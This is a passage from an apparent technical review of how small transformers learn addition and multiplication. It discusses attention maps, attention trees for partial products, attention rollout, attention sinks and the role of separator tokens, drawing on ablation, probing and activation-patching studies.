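Kruthoff also trained one-layer networks on three-digit sums and compared their attention maps at different points in training. The staircases appeared suddenly, sometimes at different times in the two heads, and accuracy rose sharply when they did. The staircases brought the right digits together, but the networks still lacked part of the algorithm, and none became perfect. Their hidden states distinguished columns that add up to 10 or more from those that add up to less, but they never distinguished digits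 that need a carry from digits that don't.

The attention may start to improve before accuracy does. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* measures this with attention progress, which is the share of the total attention that falls on the right squares:

$$\text{attention progress}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here Ω is the set of squares the task requires. A row with a weight of 0.3 on each of two required digits and the rest on other tokens scores 0.6. The absolute values are needed because the main experiments use attention without a softmax, so weights can be negative.

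In the main experiment, a network with one layer and one head receives 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling and had not yet dropped suddenly.

Changing the attention during training changed the length of the plateau. Multiplying the weights on the required squares by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 delayed learning considerably. In another experiment, a network that started with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained one, and had to learn only the remaining parts, had no plateau. A network that started with the trained MLP instead still had one. For this task, the network took longer to learn where to attend than to learn what to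 do with the numbers.

Kruthoff's sudden staircases and this gradual progress may be compatible. One pass through Kruthoff's training data takes at least 147 steps, so a change over 100 steps would look sudden from one pass to the next. But the tasks and networks differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports similar training curves for four-digit addition with reversed answers. During the plateau, the network already predicts the highest answer digit correctly, which is always 0 or 1, although it writes that digit last. Quirke and Barez also found that their network learned the first answer digit much faster than the others, which fits the highest-first order that Zhao and colleagues observed.

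Quirke and Barez also separated the training sums by subtask. For the middle digits, the loss fell earlier on sums without a carry than on sums with one, as we would expect if the network has to add digits before it can adjust the result. But the difficulty of an answer digit doesn't depend only on how many columns affect it. At the end of training, the loss was 0.003 for the thousands digit and 0.046 for the tens digit, even though the carry into the tens digit depends on only one column. The proposed algorithm doesn't explain this difference.

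### Correct sums from a diffuse map

Attention progress requires a list of the right squares, so a network that solves the task another way can score low and still answer correctly. The ordinary two-digit adder that Draye and colleagues trained is probably an example, because it adds correctly even though its attention covers almost all positions.

Their sparse adder, whose maps are much easier to read, has a gate for each pair of query and key tokens. The gate is open with probability

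$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

and the network multiplies the softmax weight by 1 if it is open and by 0 if it is closed. Training penalises the expected number of open gates as well as wrong predictions. A closed gate removes the connection completely, whereas a softmax alone would leave a small weight. The remaining weights in a row can therefore add up to less than 1.

In the published examples, the sparse adder's second layer attends to a carry only when the sum has one, and does so twice when there are two. Averaging the attention maps over all sums would make this look like a weak connection.

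The comparison shows that a readable solution exists for this task and this size of network, but nothing in ordinary training favours it. A network can spread information across many positions and combine it again in later layers, so it may be using an algorithm even if its attention map is messy. Correct answers don't prove that it is, because there are only 10,000 pairs of two-digit operands, counting those with leading zeros, and a network might memorise many of the sums.

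Kruthoff's three-layer adders offer better evidence that an algorithm can be present without a clear attention pattern for each step. Ablating any single head in the second or third layer had no significant effect on accuracy. The hidden states still changed in the same order as in the two-layer networks, first separating columns that add up to 10 or more from the rest, and later separating digits that need a carry from those that don't. Ablating the final MLP again removed most of the carries. Several heads shared the decision about the carry, but the algorithm was recognisable from these intermediate results.

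A sparse network's attention map is not a reliable substitute for an ordinary network's map. Draye and colleagues tested this by training the language model GPT-2 further until only 0.22% of its attention links remained active. On two language tasks, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. Only 5–10% of the sparse model's links were among the strongest links of the same head in the original model, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, which Draye and colleagues consider a natural result of their method. To find out how an ordinary adder works, researchers still have to examine that model's hidden states and test its components.

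## Multiplication: attention that stores and fetches partial products

Addition works column by column, so an attention map that marks the right columns explains much of the calculation. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so an answer digit can depend on many products. It resembles addition only when one of the numbers has a single digit.

### Multiplying by one digit

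Besides addition, Qiu and colleagues trained one-layer networks on multiplication problems such as 57257×2=114514. Counting tokens from 0 and digits from the units, digit i of the long number is at position 4−i, the multiplier is at position 6 and the equals sign is at position 7. When the answer is written in the usual order, row 12−i of the attention map predicts answer digit i. The digit to be multiplied is always 8 tokens back, so attention to it forms a diagonal band. Attention to the multiplier should form a vertical stripe because its position is fixed. When the answer is reversed, row 7+i predicts digit i, and the band becomes an anti-diagonal where row and position add up to 11.

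The published maps have staircases in these two directions. In plain order, the three heads are one token apart, as in addition. One attends to the digit to be multiplied, and the other two attend to lower digits that affect the carry. Three adjacent digits are sometimes too few to determine the carry, since 33333×3 is 99999 but 33334×3 is 100002. Accuracy in plain order was 89.8% with three heads and only 91.2% with six. When the answers were reversed, accuracy was 99.8% with three heads and 100% with four.

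Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, describe an important difference between the maps. When the answer is reversed, one head attends mainly to answer digits that the network has already written. Arithmetic explains why this helps. Let d be the long number's digit in the previous column, u the multiplier and c the answer digit written there. Then

$$d\,u-c=10\times\text{carry out}-\text{carry in}$$

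The incoming carry is at most 8, so dividing the left-hand side by 10 and rounding up gives the outgoing carry. In 47134×9=424206, the tens column has 3×9=27 and the written digit is 0, so the outgoing carry is (27−0)/10=2.7 rounded up, or 3. The adder that takes its carry from a+b−c uses the same idea.

Qiu and colleagues tested what each head does in the reversed network by replacing the head's output with its average and measuring the loss on three subtasks.

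| Ablated head | Multiplying the digit pair | Carry from the previous column | Cascading carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head matters most for one subtask, though the heads are not independent. Qiu and colleagues call each head's effects on the other subtasks minor, but a loss of 1.258 corresponds to a probability of about 28% for the correct digit, down from almost 100%.

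### When products share a column

Let a_i and b_j be the digits of two numbers, counted from the units. Bai and colleagues write the calculation as

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \hat c_k/10\right\rfloor$$

Here s_k is the column sum, which adds up all the partial products that belong in column k. The running value ĉ_k also includes the incoming carry. Its last digit is the answer digit c_k, and the rest is the carry r_k. For 12×34, this gives 408:

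| Column k | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1×4 + 2×3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1×3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The tens column shows why a single layer's attention map is no longer enough to identify the calculation. A row that attends to all four digits could be computing 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 or 2×4 + 1×3 = 11, and the map would look the same. Attention only adds up value vectors, so in a one-layer network the MLP at a single position has to multiply several pairs of digits and add the products. Carries are also larger than in addition, where they never exceed 1 for two numbers, and can reach 35 in the product of two four-digit numbers.

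Qiu and colleagues found that one-layer networks fail in the columns that partial products share. With a five-digit number and a multiplier that varied only in its units digit, accuracy in plain order was 85.3%. It fell to 5.2% when the tens digit also varied, and to 0% when all five digits did. In another test, only the first and last of the multiplier's five digits varied, so the two sets of products overlapped in just two columns. Accuracy was 40.2% and 28.6% in those columns and at least 85% in all the others.

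The study then tried three changes modelled on how people learn arithmetic: reversing the answer so that the lowest digit comes first, writing out intermediate steps, and adding layers to increase the network's capacity. Reversal alone did not help a one-layer network multiply two five-digit numbers. Adding layers raised accuracy to 79.1%, and writing out steps raised it to 80.2%. Combining reversal with either one raised accuracy above 99%. But in division, which people begin at the highest digit, reversal lowered the deeper network's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%.

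Depth and reversal may not have been enough. In the 2024 paper, deeper networks with reversed answers reached only 8.7%. They needed extra easy examples, in which the multiplier has one non-zero digit, to reach 99.9%. The 2026 figures of 79.1% and 99.9% match the 2024 paper's results for 12 layers, so the 2026 networks probably had the easy examples too.

### Two layers that multiply four-digit numbers

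Bai and colleagues studied how a network with two layers and four heads per layer multiplies two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written lowest digit first. They trained it from scratch using implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the intermediate steps, which for 12×34 would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of these steps, until only questions and answers remained. The trained network answered every test question correctly without writing any steps.

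A network of the same size trained on the same 80,800 problems without steps got under 1% of answers entirely right, and one with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Bai and colleagues call this standard fine-tuning, although the small networks started from scratch in both cases. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with 12 layers and reversed answers, so depth alone doesn't explain the failure. Their easy examples may account for some of the difference.

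The example 8331×5015=41779965 illustrates how the successful network calculates the third answer digit, c₂. The digits of 8331 are a₀=1, a₁=3, a₂=3 and a₃=8, and those of 5015 are b₀=5, b₁=1, b₂=0 and b₃=5. Before predicting c₂, the network writes c₀=5 and c₁=6. One second-layer head then attends from the prediction slot to b₀, b₂ and c₁, and another attends from the same slot to b₃, a separator symbol and c₀.

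Taken as single digits, these tokens make little sense as a choice, because a₀, a₁ and a₂ are all missing. The first layer explains it. Its heads had already attended from these tokens to pairs of operand digits:

| Token the second layer attends to | Digits the first layer brought there | Products in 8331×5015 |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3×5 = 15 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁ (one head), a₀ and b₂ (another) | 3×1 = 3 and 1×0 = 0 |
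| c₀ | a₁ and b₀ (one head), a₀ and b₁ (another) | 3×5 = 15 and 1×1 = 1 |
| b₃ | a₀ and b₁ | 1×1 = 1 |

The tokens b₀ and b₂ supply the column sum, 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. The token c₀ supplies the products of the column below, 15 + 1 = 16, which carries 1. The running value is 18 + 1 = 19, so c₂ is 9.

Bai and colleagues call this structure an attention tree. The answer digit is the root, the tokens that store pairs are the branches, and the operand digits are the leaves. They describe the stored pairs as a cache because several later rows can fetch the same pair. The causal mask limits where the network can store a pair. For example, the token b₀ cannot attend to b₂, so the network cannot store a product with b₂ at any token before b₂.

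The tree is missing a₀b₀, the product that determines the carry into the tens. No token in the table has this pair. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network reuses information about a₀ and b₀ fetched at other tokens, or obtains a₀ through a faint attention weight. The network may also not need this product. It has already written c₁, and because the carry into the tens is at most 8, the carry out of the tens is (s₁ − c₁)/10 rounded up, here (16 − 6)/10 = 1. This shortcut fails for higher digits, where incoming carries can exceed 9.

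### Following a weight through two maps

The same procedure works for any answer digit:

1. In each second-layer map, find the row that predicts the digit and note which tokens have large weights.
2. In each first-layer map, go to the rows of those tokens and note which digits they attend to.
3. Record which digits one head brings to the same token, since these are the candidate pairs.
4. Compare the pairs with the partial products in the formula.

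Multiplying the two weights along a path measures how strong the path is. If the prediction slot gives b₂ a weight of 0.4, and b₂ gives a₁ a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, the path from a₁ has a weight of 0.2. Adding up the paths through every intermediate token m gives the total weight from row t back to digit j:

$$\sum_m A^{(2)}_{tm}A^{(1)}_{mj}$$

This is the matrix product of the two attention matrices. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) extends it to any number of layers under the name attention rollout. Tokens also keep their own information in the residual stream, so rollout replaces each attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself (*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, 2022).

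For multiplication, however, the total discards the most useful information, which is how the digits are paired. Suppose that three tokens each get a third of the second-layer attention, and that each divides its own first-layer attention equally between one digit of a and one of b. Each of the six digits then has a total weight of 1/6, however they are paired. In 8331×5015, the products of the correct pairs, a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, add up to 18, while a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ add up to 8. Averaging the first-layer heads causes the same problem at b₂, where two pairs arrive through different heads. An analyst therefore has to keep track of both the intermediate token and the head.

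A path weight also ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) gives an extreme example from DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model. The model distinguishes the parts of an image well enough to segment images and estimate depth, even though its rollout suggests that it gives every part nearly the same representation. Two layers leave less room for such errors, but even then a high path weight doesn't prove that the information arrived intact.

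### From digit pairs to products

The attention tree shows that pairs of digits meet at the right tokens, but not that the network multiplies them. If a first-layer head gives one digit a share α of its attention and the other digit the rest, Bai and colleagues write its output as

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

where A_i and B_j are the vectors the head copies for the two digits, leaving out position information. All the possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set obtained by adding every vector from one set to every vector from another. In a three-dimensional plot of the outputs, there is a cluster for each value of one digit, and inside it a small copy of the same shape for the other digit. These outputs identify the pair of digits, but they aren't products yet.

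Better evidence for products comes from linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a hidden state as a weighted sum of its components. Bai and colleagues probed for the running value ĉ_k after the second layer's attention but before its MLP. The probe's error was much lower in the successful network than in the one trained without steps. If the second layer's attention weights hardly change from question to question, its heads can only add up what the tokens already contain. An accurate running value therefore suggests that the first layer's MLP did most of the multiplying.

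They also swapped one operand digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 samples for each combination. In the successful network, answer digits responded to the operand digits they depend on. The network trained without steps lacked the right links between early operand digits and the middle of the answer. These tests support the attention tree but don't remove individual links from it, so they don't show how much the network depends on each one.

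The last step turns the running value into a digit. In the successful network's final hidden states, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. A combination of six periodic functions reproduces these states almost exactly (median R² of 0.99). The unsuccessful network's states have no obvious pattern.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

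Without intermediate steps, the network quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂. It never learned c₃ to c₆, even after 60 passes through the data. About 81% of its digits were right, but almost every whole answer had an error. The middle digits were the only ones still producing a training signal, so Bai and colleagues conclude that training was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer helped. They attribute this to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit depends on many products of digits spread across the input.

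To test this explanation, they trained the two-layer network without steps but with an auxiliary loss. They attached a linear readout to two second-layer heads and trained it to predict the running value at each answer digit:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h}-\hat c_k\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss, z is the readout's prediction from head h, and λ weights the auxiliary loss. Accuracy rose to 99%. The network learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with c₅ last.

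Its attention maps contain a similar tree, but one second-layer head also attends directly to all the digits needed for each answer digit, forming a parallelogram. This shape follows from the formula, because a_i is multiplied by b₀ to b₃ and so contributes directly to columns i to i+3. Each operand digit therefore matters for four consecutive answer rows, starting one row later than the digit before it.

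The auxiliary loss shows that a two-layer network can learn the task without written steps. It is weaker evidence that distance was the obstacle, because it also gives the network the correct running value for every training example. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long distances come from writing the numbers in a row and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

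Wei's network had a much easier task, though. The grid already contains every product a_i b_j, which the first layer of Bai and colleagues' network has to prepare, and training supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step. Transformers learned these single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat them. Wei's result shows that multiplication doesn't require long-range connections, but it doesn't show how to train a transformer that reads the digits in a row. Changing the format can help there too. Satariyan and colleagues raised accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting spaces between the digits, without written steps or an auxiliary loss.

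### Do networks converge on one algorithm?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that transformers trained on multiplication converge on a consistent algorithm. Networks trained with other random seeds or optimisers behaved similarly, and the attention maps for 10-digit and 15-digit numbers showed the same three subtasks. But all this evidence comes from one-layer networks that multiply by a single digit. Even for this task, the algorithm depends on the format, since only the reversed version can use the lower answer digits to work out the carry. With fewer than three heads, one head combines several subtasks, and with more than three, several heads do the same one.

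The study also compares the networks' order of learning with that of people, because the networks mastered simple subtasks before cascading carries. They learned the units digit fastest, but this order isn't universal. Zhao and colleagues observed networks that learned the highest digit first, and the same pattern occurred in larger networks, with different position encodings and in a pretrained language model.

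For longer multipliers, Bai and colleagues test this more directly by comparing networks of the same size on the same task. Ordinary training produced no working algorithm. The two methods that succeeded both produced attention trees, which gives some support to the idea of a preferred solution. Only the auxiliary loss led to the parallelogram head, but they examined one network per method, so that difference could also come from the random starting weights.

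The successful network's attention tree collects single-digit products that belong in the same column, so its hidden layers don't simply carry out the written steps. Those steps multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and keep a running total, as in 48 + 360 = 408.

Studies of simpler tasks suggest why the two can differ. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gradually removed written steps from tasks such as keeping a running sum modulo n. They found that networks can replace the step-by-step procedure with a parallel shortcut, which is often less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. With the number of parameters fixed, wide networks learned to do without the steps more reliably than deep ones, which is evidence against each removed step moving into its own layer.

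Under suitable conditions, though, the levels of a calculation can line up with the layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for parity, where the written steps combine bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. As training removes one level of the steps at a time, each layer learns to compute one level. The paper's simplified transformer has a fixed MLP and an attention mask that separates the levels in advance, so much of the structure is built in. Real multiplication networks are less constrained. In the one trained by Satariyan and colleagues, the carry into some middle columns first appears in the prediction slot of the next higher digit, and only later in the slot where it is used. Bai and colleagues don't describe this route.

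## Attention to separators, equals signs and start tokens

Strong attention weights in arithmetic networks often involve tokens that aren't digits, such as an equals sign, a space or a marker at the start of the sequence. These tokens have no numerical value of their own, but earlier layers can write information about the digits into their residual vectors. A strong weight at such a token usually has one of three explanations:

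- The token is a query in a prediction slot, and it gathers what the next digit needs.
- The token is a key where an earlier layer stored a result, such as a partial product in multiplication.
- The token is an attention sink, which takes large weight while passing on little information.

### Signs in the map and tests that decide

When a token is a prediction slot, the strong attention weights are in its own row. Examples are the equals sign in 54321+77779= and an equals sign that retrieves the values of variables. We can test this interpretation by replacing the token's residual vector, at some layer before the last, with the one from another problem. If the token's position has gathered the information needed to predict the digit, the predicted digit should change to match the other problem.

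When a token stores a result or acts as a sink, the strong weights are in its column of the attention map. A stored result usually gets weight only from the rows that use it, and in an earlier layer the token's own row attends to digits. A sink tends to form a vertical stripe through most of the map, whatever the digits are, but a stored result that many rows use can also form one.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two computations behind such stripes in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In some heads, the value vector of the favoured token was less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream. In others, the value vector had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position. They call the favoured token a sink in both cases. The survey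 *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to tokens that contribute little information.

The length of the value vector is a good first test, because a head can't attend strongly to a long value vector and still have almost no output. Suppose a token gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and the longest value vector has length V. Fesser and colleagues prove that the token's value vector v then satisfies

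$$\|v\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For a weight of at least 0.9 and an output of at most 0.05V, the limit is 0.15V/0.9, or about 0.17V.

They also intervened on the favoured tokens and measured how much the final image representation changed. The first two columns of results below summarise their findings, and the last column shows what we would expect of a stored carry or partial product.

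| Intervention | Attention sink | Same vector for every input | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero | little change | large change | wrong answers |
| Swap in the token's value vector from another input | little change | much smaller change | answers that match the other problem |
| Block attention to the token | large change | large change | wrong answers |

Swapping is therefore the deciding test for a stored result. Blocking attention to a token is the least informative test, because the softmax then gives that token's weight to other tokens. For example, in an adder that Cho and colleagues built by hand, one head averages a column's two digits and a dollar sign that counts as zero. The network then triples the average to recover the sum. For the digits 4 and 5, this gives 3 × (4 + 5 + 0)/3 = 9. Setting the dollar sign's value to zero changes nothing, but blocking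 attention to it raises each digit's weight from 1/3 to 1/2, so the result becomes 3 × (4 + 5)/2 = 13.5.

### Spaces as prediction slots

Satariyan and colleagues raised the accuracy of their six-layer multiplication network from 1% to 89% by putting spaces between the digits. In this format, 12×34=408 becomes 0 0 1 2 * 0 0 3 4 = 0 0 0 0 0 4 0 8. The three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The 1% comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap because it is much larger than the differences between those three runs.

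Without spaces, most prediction slots are digits, and the residual vector there has to represent one digit while the network computes the next. With spaces, the network predicts each answer digit at a slot that doesn't represent a digit. The residual vectors at such a slot form a ring when plotted along their main directions of variation. After layer 3, the angle on the ring corresponds to the carry into column 3, which ranges from 0 to 30 (layers and columns are numbered from 0). After layer 5, the last layer, the vectors are grouped by answer digit instead.

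Products with no carries occupy only a short arc of the ring, and those with seven carries fill almost all of it, because products with many carries include more of the possible carry values. The difference doesn't mean that the network encodes the carry differently in the two cases.

Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network uses these vectors. They took a problem with a carry of 10 into a column and replaced the vector in the slot with one from a problem with a carry of 5 and, in most cases, the same column sum. If the partial products in the column add up to 23, for example, a carry of 10 gives a total of 33 and the digit 3, while a carry of 5 gives 28 and the digit 8. In column 3, the digit changed to match the new carry in 46% of cases when they patched after layer 2, 67% after layer 3 and 84% after layer 4. Patching after layer 5 would not test whether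 the network uses the vector, because the slot's vector then determines the digit directly.

The slot may not contain the carry as a separate quantity. Because the column sums match, a vector that encodes the total of 28 would pass this test just as well as one that encodes the carry of 5.

Patching the column 4 digit's own slot had no effect up to layer 3. Patching the column 5 slot after layers 2 and 3 changed the column 4 digit in 36–39% of cases. The network writes the highest digit first, so the column 5 slot comes earlier, and its own carry depends on the carry into column 4. By layer 4, patching the column 4 slot had an effect in 15% of cases. A space can therefore be the prediction slot for one digit and also store a carry for the next.

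Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that move the carry between slots. If one head does this directly, its map should have strong weights from a space to the space two tokens back.

They also did not isolate why spaces help. A free slot for each digit is one plausible explanation, but spaces also give the network more positions for computing and change how the columns line up. To test these explanations, they suggest putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer, and trying a different filler token.

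### A marker that stores an intermediate result

Models with hidden reasoning steps provide stronger evidence of a result stored at a token that isn't a digit. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies small transformers that process six vectors between the question and the answer, instead of writing out intermediate steps. One special token marks the start of these hidden steps and another marks the end. An answer token follows, and the model predicts the answer from there. In the simplest task, the model receives three numbers and computes

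$$s_2=x_1x_2+1 \pmod{50},\qquad s_3=s_2x_3+1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 4, 9 and 3, s₂ is 37 and the answer is 112 modulo 50, which is 12.

In several heads, the answer token attends strongly to x₃, the last input. To test whether this matters, the researchers changed x₃ and then restored residual vectors from the original run. Restoring them at the hidden steps never recovered the original answer, but restoring the answer token's vector after the second of three layers always did. The model therefore combines x₃ with s₂ at the answer token to predict the answer.

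The model obtains s₂ from the hidden steps. When the researchers stopped the answer token from attending to any of the six steps or to either marker, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. Restoring attention to the second step alone raised accuracy to 97%, while restoring it to the end marker alone gave only 4%. The end marker could absorb spare attention just as well as a hidden step, so the drop in accuracy can't be explained by that attention having nowhere to go. The 97% result also supports a direct route for x₃, since the answer token could not attend to either marker in that test.

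The start marker affects the answer in a way that the answer token's row doesn't show. With attention allowed only to this marker, accuracy was 4.9%, so the answer token doesn't get s₂ from there. But when the researchers replaced the marker's vector with one from a problem with the same x₃ but a different s₂, the model gave the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The marker must therefore store information about s₂ that later hidden steps use.

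The same swap at the fifth hidden step worked in only 0.5% of cases, even though a linear probe could still decode s₂ there. The original s₂ probably still reaches the answer token from earlier steps, so a result can be stored at a token without determining the answer.

The direct route from the last input to the answer token remained in longer tasks, including one with 31 updates. But with four or more updates, the hidden steps usually contained only the last one or two intermediate results.

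### Why attention sinks form

A language model can save memory on long texts by keeping keys and values only for the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this made Llama-2-13B's predictions much worse. Its perplexity was 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity rose only to 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, so the content of these tokens hardly mattered.

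Xiao and colleagues used the name "attention sinks" for tokens that receive heavy attention even though they carry little useful information. They traced these sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is useful. The first tokens are suited to absorbing this weight because nearly every later token can attend to them.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains how a sink can attract attention without affecting the output much. In Llama3-8B, the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which produces a high score. Its value vector is much shorter than average. Sinks also appeared on random text and in a model with only 14 million parameters. They did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where the weights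 in a row don't have to add up to 1. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the median length of sinks' value vectors in several models was 5–30% of that of a typical value vector in the same head.

A sink lets a head act only when a condition holds. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the shortest value vector. They argue that sinks also keep deep models from mixing information from different tokens too much. A carry head could work the same way, putting its attention on a sink whenever there is no carry. The sparse adder of Draye and colleagues doesn't need a sink for this because it can close a connection completely.

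*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model needs a sink for a task in which it should act only after a trigger. Other tasks may allow another solution. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) describes how heads can also stop information from passing between tokens by having each token attend to itself. A strong main diagonal can therefore indicate an inactive head too.

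These accounts explain why a sink is useful, but not how the model comes to treat the first token differently. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, attribute the difference to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value vector, whereas later tokens usually receive a mixture of value vectors. To test this, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1% to 74%. The share rose in all five models they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the first token's position code had little effect.

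Punctuation may become a sink for the same reason. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that Llama-2-7B has extremely large activations at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, and that such activations attract attention. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers, whatever text comes before them, which makes them much like the first token.

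The causal mask probably doesn't fully explain attention sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the geometry of the hidden states changes two or three layers before a sink appears, and that editing this geometry can alter the sink. The effect varies in strength between groups of prompts, and later layers can weaken it.

Newer models may have fewer sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes a gate on each head's output, used in Qwen3-Next, that reduces attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When Fesser and colleagues added such gates to a vision transformer, the sinks with tiny value vectors disappeared, but tokens that supply a shared vector became much more common. A vertical stripe in a gated model is therefore less likely to mean that the head is inactive.

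Sinks make arithmetic attention maps harder to read. In 54321+77779=132100, the first token is an operand digit, and the model needs it at row 12 to predict the ten-thousands digit. Strong attention to that 5 could mean that the model is using the digit, that the token is a sink, or both. A dedicated start token reduces this ambiguity by giving the sink its own position. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model with such a token, that token alone was enough to keep the model's predictions stable on long texts.

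The usual way of counting sinks also fails on short sums. Gu and colleagues use sequences of 64 tokens and count a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over all rows, exceeds 0.3. In 12+34=46, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8. The average is 0.34, so this head would count as having a sink even though it favours no token.

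### Newlines in long lists of numbers

Large language models make many mistakes when they count or search through long lists of numbers. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these errors by replacing the space or comma after every sixteenth number with a newline. Across ten tasks and nine models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 69.9%. It rose from 42.7% to 76.7% for counting the 1s in a list of zeros and ones, but barely changed for logical questions about lists (36.3% to 36.7%). Among the Qwen3 models compared, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with newlines, and gains began at 4 billion.

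One experiment tested how newlines affect attention by giving a Qwen3 model ten random sequences of 20 digits, either with spaces throughout or with a newline after every eighth digit. Later digits consistently attended more to the newlines than to the corresponding spaces. They also attended less to digits in earlier segments.

Sun, Liu and colleagues explain this drop with the softmax. A high score for the newline increases the denominator, which shrinks the weights on earlier digits. But it also shrinks the weights on digits in the current segment by the same factor. If the current and earlier segments each have half of the attention, and a newline takes 40% without changing any other score, both segments drop to 30%, so the model still attends to them equally. To shift the balance, the newline must also change the queries or keys of the digits.

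They call the newline an attention sink, but they measured only the attention weight it receives. They also cite earlier evidence that separators can contain information about the text before them, so the newline could instead hold a stored result. In a counting task, for example, this could be the number of 1s in the segment. Swapping the newline's value vector with one from a segment with a different count would test this.

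### What a separator adds to the layout

A separator changes an attention map even if the algorithm stays the same. In 54321+77779=132100, the digits to be added are 12 and 6 tokens before the position that makes the prediction. With a space between all symbols, they are 25 and 13 tokens before it, and every second row of the answer predicts a space instead of a digit. This leaves gaps in the diagonal bands, which an analyst could mistake for missing steps in the algorithm.

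A separator can also affect which solution the network learns, by adding a position for computing or by marking a boundary. Sun, Liu and colleagues replaced one delimiter with another, which did not lengthen the sequence, so extra positions can't explain the improvement. In the networks of Satariyan and colleagues, the spaces did add positions, and patching showed that the network computes there. Extra positions help only if a later layer can use their results, and the adder of Quirke and colleagues had only one layer.

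Researchers could test whether the number of separators or their placement matters by putting the same number of spaces in one block before the equals sign. If multiplication accuracy stayed near 89%, the extra positions alone would be enough, but if it fell to around 1%, the network would need the spaces between the digits.

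## Variables: finding the assigned value before adding

In 54321+77779, the format fixes the distance from each prediction slot to the digits needed there. When an operand is a name, as in f+19, the network first has to find the value assigned to f, which could be in many places earlier in the sequence. Variable binding means linking a name to its value so the network can retrieve the value later. The attention that retrieves it depends on which tokens match rather than on a fixed distance, so it doesn't form a diagonal band.

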